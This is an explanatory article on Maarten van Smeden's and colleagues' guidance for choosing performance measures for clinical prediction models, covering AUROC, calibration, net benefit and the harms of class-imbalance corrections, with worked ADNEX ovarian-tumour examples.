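# Maarten van Smeden's guidance on performance measures for evaluating predictive AI in medicine

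## The guidance, its authors and the terms it uses

A clinical prediction model is a statistical or AI model that uses characteristics such as age, symptoms, family history and blood pressure to estimate the probability that a patient has or will develop a health condition. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) report more than 400 models for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, more than 300 for cardiovascular disease and more than 600 for the prognosis of covid-19. Doctors routinely use very few of them. Collins and colleagues blame this above all on the scarcity of fair tests of how well the models predict, but also on small samples, incomplete reporting and the lack of any clear link to a clinical decision.

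A fair test of a predictive model needs a performance measure, and there are many to choose from. The trade-press article *AI Metrics Taxonomy Aims to Standardise Medical Evaluation* describes a taxonomy of 207 metrics for medical AI. *A leakage-aware and interpretable machine learning framework for ovarian cancer prediction*, a 2026 paper, uses thirteen measures plus a table of right and wrong classifications. Some measures have two names. Machine-learning researchers say "recall" for what doctors call sensitivity, and "precision" for positive predictive value.

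Medical, statistical and machine-learning sources also disagree on which scores to trust, especially for imbalanced data, where only a small share of patients have the condition. *Standardised Transparent Orthopaedic Reporting and Modelling for AI (STORM‐AI)*, a reporting guideline for orthopaedics, calls the Matthews correlation coefficient and F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) particularly important for such data. *A Unified Framework for Statistical Inference and Power Analysis* also favours F1 and warns that accuracy and the AUROC can both mislead. The AUROC is the chance that a random patient with the condition gets a higher estimated probability than a random patient without it. The paper's example is prenatal screening for trisomy, where the standard test had high accuracy and a high AUROC but missed many affected pregnancies.

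Assel and Vickers (2025) take the opposite view in *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently*. They compared tests in a cancer scenario where a missed tumour can be fatal and a false alarm leads to a biopsy. F1 was highest for a test with greater specificity, although the most sensitive test is the right choice in that scenario.

### Van Smeden's part in the texts

Maarten van Smeden is a medical statistician and associate professor at University Medical Center Utrecht in the Netherlands, where he heads the methodology research programme of the Julius Center for Health Sciences and Primary Care. His UMC Utrecht staff profile, *Maarten van Smeden*, lists the development, validation and implementation of prediction models as a particular focus of his research. During the covid-19 pandemic, he and Laure Wynants of Maastricht University led an international team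 that examined how reliable prediction models for the disease were, according to the biography in Utrecht University's *Dr. Maarten van Smeden*.

*Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), a long overview in *The Lancet Digital Health*, is the text that deals most directly with the choice of performance measure. In it, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues assess 32 measures and say which ones a study should report. Van Smeden is the thirteenth of the fourteen authors, who wrote it for topic group 6 of STRATOS (STRengthening Analytical Thinking for Observational Studies), an initiative on statistical methods for observational research.

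The contributor statement credits the concept to Ben Van Calster of KU Leuven and the first draft to Van Calster and Ewout Steyerberg. The two had presented the plan at a conference in July 2024, promising an overview of measures for models with yes-or-no outcomes (Van Calster and Steyerberg, 2024, *Assessing performance when developing or validating clinical risk prediction models*). All fourteen authors share the credit for the methodology and for revising the text, so the recommendations are joint positions, not van Smeden's alone. They do fit his earlier work with Van Calster, Wynants and Steyerberg, with whom he wrote on calibration and on risk thresholds in 2019.

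The group posted a preprint in December 2024. The published article is a Viewpoint with a new title, but the 32 measures, the tally of good and bad ones, and the recommendations in its abstract are the same.

The other main source is "Evaluation of clinical prediction models", a series of three articles that The BMJ published in January 2024. Van Smeden co-wrote part 1 with twelve others. It explains how to test a model when researchers first develop it and again on new data. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* (Riley, Snell and colleagues, 2024), which he co-wrote with seven others, shows how to calculate the number of patients such a test needs. He did not co-write part 2, which sets out the series' performance measures, so the advice on measures published under his name is in the 2025 overview.

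Van Smeden co-wrote two related guides to appraising other people's published studies. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), on which he is last author, is a tool for judging a prediction model's quality and risk of bias. He is first author of *Critical appraisal of artificial intelligence-based prediction models for cardiovascular disease* (van Smeden, Heinze and colleagues).

### Five domains of performance

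Van Calster and colleagues consider only models with a binary outcome, meaning that the patient either has the event (the condition the model predicts, such as a malignant tumour) or does not. Prevalence is the proportion of people who have the event. They sort the 32 measures into five domains according to the question each measure is used to answer.

| Domain | Question | Measures | Pass both tests |
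|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Do people with the event get higher probabilities than people without it? | 3: AUROC, area under the precision-recall curve, partial AUROC | 1 |
| Calibration | Do the probabilities match the proportions of events observed? | 6: observed-to-expected ratio, calibration intercept, calibration slope, three indices of average calibration error | 6 |
| Overall performance | How close are the probabilities to what happened, coded as 0 or 1? | 9: loglikelihood, logloss, Brier score, scaled Brier score, three R-squared measures, discrimination slope, mean absolute prediction error | 7 |
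| Classification | Does the model put people into the right group? | 11: accuracy, balanced accuracy, Youden index, diagnostic odds ratio, kappa, F1, Matthews correlation coefficient, sensitivity, specificity, positive and negative predictive value | 0 |
| Clinical utility | Do the classifications lead to better decisions? | 3: net benefit, standardised net benefit, expected cost | 3 |

Discrimination and calibration are easy to confuse, but a model can do well on one and badly on the other. Suppose a model gives every patient with cancer a probability of 4% and every patient without it a probability of 2%. Its discrimination is perfect because every patient with cancer ranks above every patient without it, but its calibration is very poor because everyone in the 4% group has cancer. Measures of overall performance depend on both discrimination and calibration, so a poor value does not show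 which one is poor.

Measures of classification and clinical utility also require a decision threshold, the estimated probability at or above which the doctor intervenes. With a threshold of 10%, patients with estimated probabilities of 12% and 90% both count as high risk, and the difference between them does not affect the result. Classification measures count or compare the right and wrong labels. Measures of clinical utility also include misclassification costs, which are the harms, financial or otherwise, of treating someone who did not need treatment and of failing to treat someone who did.

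### Two tests for a measure

The table's right-hand column depends on two tests that Van Calster and colleagues apply to every measure. One test is for "properness". A measure is proper if no incorrect model has a better expected value than a model that gives the correct probabilities, and improper otherwise. A proper measure is strictly proper if only the correct probabilities reach the best expected value, and semi-proper if some incorrect ones also reach it.

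Suppose a patient's true risk is 30% and a model estimates it as *q*. The Brier score is the squared difference between estimate and outcome, with lower values better, so its expected value is 0.3(1 − *q*)² + 0.7*q*². This equals (*q* − 0.3)² + 0.21, which is smallest when *q* is exactly 0.3, as it must be for a strictly proper measure such as the Brier score. The mean absolute prediction error uses the absolute difference instead, so its expected value is 0.3(1 − *q*) + 0.7*q*, or 0.3 + 0.4*q*, which is smallest when *q* is zero. A model that gave the patient no risk at all would have an expected error of 0.30, while a model that estimated the risk correctly would have 0.42, so anyone choosing between them by this measure would pick the wrong one.

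The AUROC falls in between. It depends only on how a model ranks patients, so halving every probability leaves it unchanged. The correct probabilities give the best value, but so does any other set of probabilities that ranks patients the same way.

Van Smeden and his colleagues illustrate this with a simulation. They generated 2,000 datasets of 1,000 people from a known formula, so they knew each person's true risk. They then compared the scores of the true probabilities with those of ten distorted versions.

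- The Brier score was best for the true probabilities, at 0.177. The distorted versions scored between 0.179 and 0.442.
- The AUROC was 0.746 for the truth and also for eight of the ten distortions. For the other two it was slightly lower.
- The mean absolute prediction error was 0.354 for the truth and 0.282, the best value of all, for a version that pushed every risk below 50% towards zero and every other risk towards one.

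The authors class all three indices of average calibration error as strictly proper, which looks too generous for at least two of them, the expected calibration error and the integrated calibration index. A model that ignores its inputs could give every patient the prevalence as their estimated risk. In a large sample, its average estimate would match the observed proportion, so it would score as well on both indices as the correct probabilities. By the definition above, these two indices are therefore semi-proper at most. This does not change the tally, because a semi-proper measure still passes.

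The other test is whether a measure has a clear purpose. It may describe either statistical performance or the value of decisions, and if it describes the value of decisions, it must properly account for misclassification costs. Van Calster and colleagues fault three measures for mixing the two purposes: F1, the area under the precision-recall curve, and the partial AUROC, which covers only the part of the curve where sensitivity or specificity is acceptable. F1 and the precision-recall area leave out the true negatives, the people without the event whom the model correctly labels low risk. Leaving them out implies a judgment about which results matter, but nobody has derived that judgment from the harms in question.

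This second test relies more on judgement than the first, which is mathematical. Accuracy passes it as a purely statistical measure, but accuracy also gives a missed cancer and a needless operation the same weight, which could be seen as a judgement about how harmful each error is. This matters little, because accuracy fails on properness anyway.

Seventeen measures pass the tests of both properness and purpose, fourteen pass one, and only F1 passes neither. Of the fourteen, twelve are improper, while the area under the precision-recall curve and the partial AUROC fail only the test of purpose. All eleven classification measures are improper at the thresholds doctors would normally have reason to use. Some become semi-proper when the threshold is 50% or equals the prevalence, but clinical decisions rarely require either threshold.

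### The ADNEX case and the four essentials

Van Calster and colleagues illustrate the measures by calculating all 32 for ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Van Calster was also first author of the 2014 article on ADNEX. The data come from the International Ovarian Tumor Analysis consortium and cover 894 women recruited between 2015 and 2019, of whom 434 had a malignant tumour and 460 a benign one. The commonly recommended decision threshold is 10%, and the authors consider anything from 5% to 40% reasonable. They have put the estimated probabilities and the outcomes online so that others can recompute the results, but the full dataset is not public because of privacy rules.

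Almost half of the women in the ADNEX case (48.5%) had the event, so it cannot show how the measures behave when the event is rare, which is the situation that the dispute over F1 and the AUROC is mostly about. The authors have to rely on theory there. They argue that imbalance has received far too much attention, because the rarity of a disease in a population does not determine the harm of a wrong decision, which depends on the clinical situation.

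Their final advice depends on their judgement as well as on the two tests. They consider most of the seventeen measures that pass both tests acceptable but not essential. The Brier score is one of these, because separate checks of discrimination and calibration are more informative, although it is more useful for comparing models on the same data. They warn against all fifteen measures that fail a test, but allow four of them as description. A study may report sensitivity together with specificity, or positive together with negative predictive value, if it also reports the core set.

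The advice covers models that support medical decisions. It does not extend to tasks such as finding lesions on a scan, where it is unclear what would count as a true negative. For models within that scope, the authors consider four items essential:

- The AUROC, as the measure of discrimination.
- A calibration plot, which sets the estimated probabilities against the observed proportions of events, preferably as a smooth curve.
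- A measure of clinical utility, such as net benefit with a decision curve, which shows the net benefit across a range of reasonable thresholds.
- A plot of how the estimated probabilities are spread, with separate distributions for people with and without the event. For ADNEX, most benign tumours had very low probabilities, while the malignant ones were scattered more widely across the moderate and high range.

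## Measuring whether the estimated probabilities are right: AUROC and calibration

### Counting pairs

The AUROC is the proportion of pairs, each made up of one patient with the event and one without, in which the model gives the higher probability to the patient with the event. Suppose two patients have the event and four do not. A model estimates probabilities of 80% and 30% for the two with the event, and 40%, 20%, 10% and 5% for the other four. This makes eight pairs. The 80% patient ranks above all four patients without the event and the 30% patient above three of them, so the model orders seven of the eight pairs correctly and its AUROC is 7/8, or 0.875. Guessing would get about half the pairs right (0.5), and a perfect ranking would get them all right (1).

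AUROC stands for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The area equals the share of pairs that the model puts in the right order. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) report an AUROC of 0.91 (95% confidence interval 0.89 to 0.93) for ADNEX in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, the preprint of the 2025 overview. They see little point in printing the curve as well, partly because the thresholds are hard to read off it.

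The AUROC depends only on the order of the probabilities. If someone divided every ADNEX probability by 100, each pair would keep its order and the AUROC would stay at 0.91, but the highest possible estimate would be 1%. With a decision threshold of 10%, no woman would go for advanced surgery, even if she clearly had cancer.

Even a high AUROC doesn't show that a model is useful, and what counts as high depends on the field. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* that 0.8 might be high where strong predictors exist, and 0.6 where prediction is harder. AUROC also varies with the mix of patients, so it is risky to compare two models tested on different datasets.

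### The dispute over rare events

Critics also object that the AUROC can stay the same when lower prevalence leads to more false positives. Suppose each of the four patients without the event is replaced by five identical ones, making 20 and lowering the prevalence from 33% to 9%. The model now ranks 35 of 40 pairs correctly, so the AUROC is still 0.875. But to find both patients with the event, a doctor has to flag seven people instead of three, and the positive predictive value drops from 67% to 29%.

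Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), among others, recommend the precision-recall curve for such data. It plots positive predictive value (precision) against sensitivity (recall) at every threshold, and the area under it is the AUPRC. *Presenting artificial intelligence, deep learning, and machine learning studies to clinicians*, an introductory guide with a checklist, also recommends precision-recall analysis over the AUROC once a model is in use, because the AUROC "could overestimate the model's performance". In the toy example, adding the extra patients does lower the AUPRC, whose usual approximation, average precision, falls from 0.83 to 0.64.

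Van Calster and colleagues regard that response as a fault. Only the population has changed, and the model separates the two groups exactly as well as before, so a measure that falls must reflect something besides discrimination. A model with no predictive ability has an AUPRC equal to the prevalence. A value of 0.5 would therefore be close to chance among the ADNEX patients, almost half of whom had cancer, but far better than chance where 1% of patients have the event. The AUPRC also ignores true negatives, although sparing healthy people an operation is a large part of a medical model's purpose. Van Calster and colleagues see no grounds for calling the AUROC misleading, and cite McDermott and colleagues (2024), *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, in support.

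The toy example also supports their point that rarity does not determine how serious errors are. In the enlarged group, finding the second patient produces five false positives. A doctor with a decision threshold of 10% accepts up to nine false positives per true positive, so the search is worthwhile. At a threshold of 40%, the limit is three false positives for every two true positives, so the search is not worthwhile. The prevalence and the AUPRC are the same in both cases, so the AUPRC cannot show whether the search is worthwhile. The AUROC cannot show this either, but its defenders do not claim that it can.

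The critics are right that people can misread the AUROC. Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, warn that a model can combine a high AUROC with a very low positive predictive value when events are rare. Someone who sees an AUROC of 0.875 could easily expect a positive predictive value above 29%. Van Calster and colleagues accept that the AUROC is not enough on its own, and would report a measure of clinical utility alongside it.

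### Restricting the AUROC to relevant thresholds

In *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong*, a June 2026 editorial in the *International Journal of Medical Informatics*, Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues argue that evaluating models on the global AUROC is misleading because it treats all decision thresholds as equally relevant, while doctors work within a limited range. They propose choosing models by a "local AUROC", or by average net benefit, within that range.

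The overview rejects the nearest established measure, the partial AUROC, which counts only the area above a minimum sensitivity or specificity. The risk threshold needed to find at least 90% of cancers depends on the specificity and the prevalence, so the same requirement could mean a very low threshold in one hospital and a much higher one in another. The partial area also can't be read as the share of patient pairs that the model ranks correctly. With sensitivities below 0.8 excluded, ADNEX has a partial AUROC of 0.14 out of a possible 0.20, which is hard to explain.

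This does not fully answer Cabitza and colleagues, who want to restrict the AUROC to a range of thresholds, not sensitivities. But a threshold is a probability, so if a model's probabilities are too low, the range from 5% to 40% picks out the wrong patients, and a "local AUROC" would then mix calibration into what looks like a measure of discrimination. Their other option, average net benefit over a range of thresholds, is very close to the decision curve that the overview recommends. The disagreement is fairly small and is about whether to repair the AUROC or leave it as it is and report another measure next to it.

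### Four levels of calibration

Van Smeden and four colleagues had already argued in 2019 that researchers neglect calibration, in *Calibration: the Achilles heel of predictive analytics* (Van Calster, McLernon et al., 2019). They compare two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk that other researchers had tested on 2 million patients in the United Kingdom. NICE Framingham had a slightly higher AUROC than QRISK2-2011 (0.776 against 0.771), but it overestimated risk. At the traditional risk threshold of 20%, it would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, against 110 with the well-calibrated QRISK2.

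Miscalibration like this often comes from a change of setting. A model developed where a disease is common tends to overestimate risk where the disease is less common. Overfitting is another cause. A model too complex for its data fits random noise, which makes its estimates for new patients too extreme.

The 2019 paper and the overview distinguish four levels of calibration, each stricter than the one before. In the table, *y* is the outcome (1 for an event, 0 for none), *p* is the estimated probability, and logit(*p*) is the log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

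| Level | What must hold | How to check it | ADNEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | The average estimate equals the overall proportion of events | Observed/expected ratio, Σ*y*/Σ*p* (target 1); intercept *a* in logit P(*y* = 1) = *a* + logit(*p*) (target 0) | Ratio 1.23, intercept 0.81 |
| Weak | Also, the estimates are on average neither too extreme nor too modest | Slope *b* in logit P(*y* = 1) = *a*′ + *b* × logit(*p*) (target 1) | Slope 0.93 |
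| Moderate | Of the people with an estimate of 10%, 10% have the event, and likewise for every other estimate | Calibration plot | Curve almost entirely above the diagonal |
| Strong | Estimates match observed proportions for every combination of predictor values | Only partial checks, such as a plot for each subgroup | Separate plots by menopausal status |

The ratio of 1.23 means that ADNEX's probabilities add up to about 353 malignant tumours among the 894 women, when there were 434. The intercept of 0.81 measures the same underestimation on the log-odds scale. Adding 0.81 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.25, so an estimate of 10% should on average have been about 20%, which is a considerable error for a model with an AUROC of 0.91.

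The calibration slope measures whether the estimates are spread out too much or too little. A slope below 1 means they are too extreme (too high for people at high risk and too low for people at low risk). A slope above 1 means they are too close to the prevalence. A table in the preprint's supplement reverses these two interpretations, but the main text has them right, and the accompanying simulation confirms this, since doubling every true log-odds produced a slope of 0.50. ADNEX's slope was 0.93 (confidence interval 0.83 to 1.05), so the spread was about right and the main problem was that the estimates were too low.

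Strong calibration isn't achievable in practice, but the concept explains why estimates can be wrong for subgroups even when the overall calibration plot looks good. Suppose 200 women all get an estimate of 10%, and 20 of them have cancer. This satisfies moderate calibration at 10%. But if 5 of the cancers are among the 100 younger women and 15 are among the 100 older women, the estimate is twice the younger women's risk and two-thirds of the older women's. The overview therefore suggests calibration plots for subgroups, including minority groups where fairness is a concern.

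### Why the plot should be a smooth curve

On a calibration plot with the estimates along the horizontal axis, a perfectly calibrated model follows the diagonal, and a curve above the diagonal means the estimates are too low. The older way to draw the plot is to sort patients by estimated risk into perhaps ten equal groups and plot one point per group. The newer way is to fit a smooth curve through the data for all individuals.

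Riley and colleagues show what can be left out of a plot that has only grouped points. Their example is a model of the risk of dying within 30 days of a heart attack, developed on 2,188 patients in a large trial and tested on the other 38,642. The observed/expected ratio looked nearly perfect at 1.01, but the slope was 0.72. The smooth curve shows why. Estimates up to about 15% were good, those beyond 20% were too high, and above 30% the real risks were roughly 5 to 30 percentage points lower than the model's. Nine of the ten groups fell below 20%, and the tenth had an average estimate of about 40%. A plot with only the ten points would have shown nothing above about 40%, where the errors were largest.

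Researchers can also change the number of groups until the plot looks better. Smoothing requires a choice of method too, and different methods give somewhat different curves. A precise curve needs many patients, so the 2019 paper says the intercept and slope alone are acceptable for small datasets. Both papers on external validation recommend a confidence band around the curve, and Riley and colleagues add that the plot should be square, because a stretched axis can hide errors.

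Single-number summaries of the plot lose most of this information. The expected calibration error is the average absolute gap between the mean estimate and the observed proportion in each group, weighted by group size. The integrated calibration index averages the absolute gap between each individual's estimate and the corresponding observed proportion on the smooth curve. In the heart-attack example the index was only 0.017, an average gap of less than two percentage points, because few patients had the high estimates that were badly wrong. For ADNEX the two measures are 0.091 and 0.094. Neither value would change if the model had overestimated every risk by as much as it underestimated it, although overestimation leads to overtreatment and underestimation leads to undertreatment.

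The Hosmer-Lemeshow test is even worse. It tests whether the grouped points lie on the diagonal and returns a P value, which doesn't show the size or direction of any error and depends heavily on the number of patients. Researchers may wrongly claim good calibration because a small study found no significant difference, while in a very large study even a trivial error may be significant. The overview, the 2019 paper and Riley and colleagues all advise against the test.

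The curve also shows whether an error matters. Riley and colleagues think the relevant thresholds after a heart attack are more likely to be around 5% to 10%, where calibration was very good. Doctors would probably treat a patient the same way whether the estimated risk of death was high or very high. Someone who saw only the slope of 0.72 might have discarded a useful model.

### Risk distributions and the Brier score

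A model can be well calibrated but useless, for example if it gives every patient the prevalence as their risk. Its AUROC of 0.5 would reveal the problem, and so would a plot of the risk distributions, which would show the same single spike for people with and without the event.

For a less extreme model, the plot shows where the two groups overlap and how many patients have estimates near a decision threshold, where a small error can change the decision. It also helps readers interpret the calibration curve. In the heart-attack example, histograms under the curve show that most patients had low estimated risks and that the poorly calibrated part at the top of the curve is based on relatively few patients. The overview shows the ADNEX distributions in a separate violin plot, where each shape is wider at more common probabilities.

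One could argue for including the Brier score on the essential list, because it is strictly proper and picks up errors that the AUROC misses. Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated ADNEX, correcting its probabilities without changing their order. The Brier score improved from 0.133 to 0.118, while the AUROC stayed at 0.911.

The Brier score is hard to interpret because it depends on how common the event is. If a share π of patients have the event, a model that gives everyone the probability π scores π(1 − π). That is 0.25 when half the patients have the event but 0.0099 when 1% do (the preprint misprints the second figure as 0.09). So a useless model can score about 0.01, while ADNEX's 0.133 is respectable. The scaled Brier score corrects for this by comparing the model with that constant guess, with 0 meaning no better than the guess and 1 meaning perfect. ADNEX's scaled score is 1 − 0.133/0.25,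 or about 0.47. But even the scaled score does not show that ADNEX ranked patients well and underestimated their risks.

### What rebalancing the data does to calibration

When an event is rare, some researchers change the training data. Random undersampling discards patients without the event until the two groups are equal. Random oversampling duplicates patients with the event. SMOTE (synthetic minority oversampling technique) creates artificial patients with the event by interpolating between similar real ones. Van Smeden has co-written three studies of how these corrections affect a model's probabilities.

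In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (2022), van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues used data on 3,369 premenopausal women with an ovarian or nearby tumour, which was malignant in 20% of them. They developed logistic regression models on four-fifths of the women, with and without each correction for class imbalance, and tested them on the rest. The AUROC was 0.79 to 0.80 with or without correction. The calibration intercept was about 0.05 without correction but between −1.32 and −1.50 with it, which means the corrected models severely overestimated the risk of malignancy.

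An error of about this size is expected from the class ratio in the training data, which contained 2,177 women with benign tumours and 518 with malignant ones, or 4.2 to 1. Making the groups equal multiplies the estimated odds of cancer by about 4.2, which adds about 1.44 to their natural logarithm. A woman whose real risk is 20% then gets an estimate of about 51%. The error grows as the event becomes rarer. In simulations with an event rate of 1%, van den Goorbergh and colleagues found median intercepts of −4.5 or lower.

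At a threshold of 50%, the uncorrected standard model found only 31% of the cancers, with a specificity of 96%. Rebalancing raised sensitivity to around 70%, but lowering the uncorrected model's threshold to 19%, the prevalence in the training data, had much the same effect without changing the estimated probabilities. Across the study's 24 simulated scenarios, the median AUROC was never higher with correction than without it.

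That study covered only logistic regression. Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024), in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, extended the test to six algorithms, including random forests, support vector machines and two methods with rebalancing built in. They simulated 2,000 datasets for each of 18 scenarios, in which 50%, 20% or 2% of patients had the event. Models trained on rebalanced data again overestimated risk, and on average none was better calibrated than the uncorrected models.

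The results are more mixed than the title suggests. With 2% events, every correction improved discrimination for support vector machines and random forests, and undersampling also improved their calibration slopes. At the same event rate, the uncorrected models' calibration curves varied widely between simulated datasets. Their Brier scores of 0.02 were, to two decimals, no better than the score for giving every patient a risk of zero.

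The third study, *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance* by Piccininni and colleagues (2024), found very poor calibration in logistic and tree-based models trained on rebalanced data, both in simulations and in data from a stroke trial. It also proposes a formula to correct these models' predictions. Andersen and colleagues, a separate group, found similar results when they retrained models on ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients in total and event rates from under 2% to 35%. The AUROC fell by 0.002 with oversampling, 0.004 with undersampling and 0.01 with SMOTE, while Brier scores worsened by 0.029 to 0.080.

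The main reason to rebalance is therefore that it may improve the ranking for particular algorithms when events are very rare. The model would still need to be recalibrated afterwards. In Carriero and colleagues' simulations, adjusting the intercept removed the average overestimation but did not change the calibration slopes.

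## Measuring whether decisions improve: net benefit against F1 and accuracy

### Setting the threshold

With ADNEX, the choice is between conservative and advanced surgery, and the usual decision threshold is a 10% risk of malignancy. Of ten women with that risk, one on average has cancer. A surgeon who is only just willing to perform advanced surgery at that risk accepts nine unnecessary operations for every woman with cancer who is operated on. In effect, the surgeon values the benefit to the woman with cancer at nine times the harm to a woman without it.

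Let *B* be the benefit of intervening in someone with the event and *H* the harm of intervening in someone without it. Intervening in a patient with risk *p* gains *pB* − (1 − *p*)*H* on average, which is positive when *p*/(1 − *p*) exceeds *H*/*B*. The threshold *t* is the risk at which expected benefit and expected harm are equal, so *t* = *H*/(*H* + *B*).

Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, roughly estimate the harms for ADNEX as the percentage of women who die or suffer severe complications. Their estimates are 95% for a missed cancer, 15% for a cancer that doctors find and treat, and 5% for an unnecessary operation. Finding a cancer therefore reduces harm by 95 − 15 = 80 percentage points, and the threshold is 5/(5 + 80), or about 6%.

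The 6% is only a rough guide because reliable figures on harms are scarce and differ between places. Where waiting lists are long, for example, a false positive also delays treatment for someone who needs it. Wynants and colleagues therefore advise researchers to evaluate a model over a range of thresholds. Researchers can find the range by asking doctors for the lowest and highest number of false positives they would tolerate to find one true case. The 5% to 40% range for ADNEX came from discussions with clinicians from several countries.

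Researchers often choose the threshold from the data instead, for example by maximising the Youden index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1). This also weights the two kinds of error against each other, but nobody has chosen the weights. In the ADNEX data, finding one more of the 434 cancers raises the index by 1/434, and one more unnecessary operation among the 460 women with benign tumours lowers it by 1/460, so a missed cancer and an unnecessary operation count about equally. In a population where 1% have the disease, one more true positive would offset 99 more false positives. The weights depend only on the prevalence, and for a well-calibrated model the threshold that maximises the index equals the prevalence.

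Minimising the total number of errors has a similar problem. In the older ADNEX data that Wynants and colleagues used, where 41% of women had cancer, the threshold with the fewest errors was 31%. Their sensitivities and specificities imply that if the threshold were lowered to 6%, doctors would find about 41 more cancers and perform about 142 more unnecessary operations per 1,000 women. That is about 3.5 unnecessary operations per extra cancer found, while the estimated harms would justify up to 16. A threshold chosen from the data also tends to vary between samples, especially in small studies.

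### Net benefit for ADNEX

Once the threshold has fixed how many false positives a true positive is worth, both can go on one scale:

Net benefit = TP/*N* − (FP/*N*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives and *N* is the number of patients. At a threshold of 10%, *t*/(1 − *t*) is 1/9. ADNEX classified 578 of the 894 women as high risk, of whom 414 had cancer and 164 did not. Its net benefit is 414/894 − (164/894)/9, which is 0.463 − 0.020, or 0.443. A model that found 44.3 cancers per 100 women and led to no unnecessary operations would have the same net benefit. The highest possible net benefit is the prevalence, 0.485.

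The net benefit of 0.443 means little until it is compared with what doctors could do without a model. Giving nobody advanced surgery has a net benefit of zero. Giving it to everybody finds all 434 cancers but leads to 460 unnecessary operations, for a net benefit of 0.428. ADNEX's net benefit is 0.0144 higher, which, multiplied by nine, corresponds to about 13 fewer unnecessary advanced operations per 100 women, with no loss in cancers found.

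A direct count gives the same 13. Compared with operating on everybody, using ADNEX spares 33 in every 100 women an unnecessary advanced operation but misses 2.2 cancers. Each missed cancer counts as much as nine unnecessary operations, so subtracting about 20 from the 33 leaves 13.

That gain is worthwhile, though perhaps smaller than people would expect from an AUROC of 0.91. Nearly half of these women had cancer and the threshold is low, so advanced surgery for everybody was already a decent policy, and the AUROC does not compare the model with that policy.

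### Decision curves and expected cost

A decision curve repeats this calculation across the range of reasonable thresholds and compares the model with the two default policies. For the ADNEX data, the net benefit of operating on everybody falls from 0.458 at a threshold of 5% to 0.142 at 40%, because each unnecessary operation counts for more as the threshold rises. ADNEX has a higher net benefit than both defaults over the whole range. Doctors who prefer thresholds of 5% and 40% can therefore agree that the model helps, even if they would treat some patients differently.

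A decision curve sometimes reveals problems that other measures miss. In *Decision curve analysis*, Vickers, Van Calster and colleagues (2023) describe a comparison of two models for deciding which men with a raised prostate-specific antigen level need a biopsy. One had the better AUROC (0.67 against 0.61) but was somewhat miscalibrated, so it was unclear which to use. The decision curve showed that neither was better than biopsying every man unless the threshold was above 30%, and few men would require a 30% risk of cancer before agreeing to a biopsy.

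Expected cost, which the 2025 overview accepts as an alternative, is the proportion of false negatives times their cost plus the proportion of false positives times theirs. With a cost of 9 for a false negative and 1 for a false positive, ADNEX at a threshold of 10% has an expected cost of (20 × 9 + 164)/894, or 0.385. But the method uses the threshold with the lowest expected cost, which for ADNEX was 6%, at a cost of 0.355. Because ADNEX underestimates risk, women with an estimate of 6% probably have a real risk above 10%. Minimum expected cost therefore shows what a model could achieve if someone retuned the threshold, whereas net benefit shows what happens if doctors take the probabilities at face value, which seems closer to how most of them would use a risk calculator.

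### Recalibrating ADNEX

Van Calster and colleagues corrected this underestimation by recalibrating the model on the same 894 women. The table compares the results at the 10% threshold, with advanced surgery for everyone as the reference.

| | ADNEX | Recalibrated ADNEX | Surgery for everybody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 414 | 427 | 434 |
| Cancers missed | 20 | 7 | 0 |
| Unnecessary advanced operations | 164 | 269 | 460 |
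| Women spared one | 296 | 191 | 0 |
| Sensitivity | 95.4% | 98.4% | 100% |
| Specificity | 64.3% | 41.5% | 0% |
| Positive predictive value | 71.6% | 61.4% | 48.5% |
| Negative predictive value | 93.7% | 96.5% | – |
| Accuracy | 0.794 | 0.691 | 0.485 |
| F1 | 0.818 | 0.756 | 0.654 |
| Matthews correlation coefficient | 0.625 | 0.480 | – |
| Net benefit | 0.443 | 0.444 | 0.428 |

Recalibration moved 118 women above the threshold. Thirteen of them had cancer and 105 did not, so their risk as a group was 11%. This was just above the 10% threshold, so advanced surgery was narrowly the right choice for them, and net benefit rose slightly. Accuracy, F1 and the Matthews correlation coefficient (the correlation between the model's labels and the outcomes) all dropped sharply. Someone using any of these three measures to choose between the models would reject the recalibrated one.

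The gain in net benefit is tiny, and it may be slightly overstated because the recalibration used the same women as the test. A doctor who would accept only eight unnecessary operations per cancer would see almost no difference between the two versions. The example shows that accuracy can fall sharply while decisions stay about equally good, but not that recalibration helped patients much.

A different weakness of sensitivity, specificity and the predictive values is that each is easy to maximise alone. Operating on every patient, for example, gives perfect sensitivity, so the overview accepts these measures only in pairs. It considers the predictive values more practical because they are conditional on the model's label, which the doctor has, whereas sensitivity and specificity are conditional on an outcome that isn't known yet.

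### The prices that accuracy and F1 set

Accuracy is net benefit at a threshold of 50%, plus a constant. At that threshold the weight *t*/(1 − *t*) is 1, so net benefit is (TP − FP)/*N*. Adding the share of people without the event, which doesn't depend on the model, gives accuracy. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) make this point more formally in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, and conclude that accuracy suits only decisions in which both errors are equally bad. They also used a language model to check which measures appeared in 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2024. At the two general conferences, more than half of the papers on yes-or-no classification used accuracy. At the health conference, the AUROC was the most common measure.

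In the overview's simulation, where about 30% of people have the event, accuracy is misleading at a threshold of 10%. The true probabilities have an accuracy of 0.408 and a net benefit of 0.231. The distorted version that pushes risks away from 50%, towards zero or one, has a higher accuracy (0.737) but a lower net benefit (0.096).

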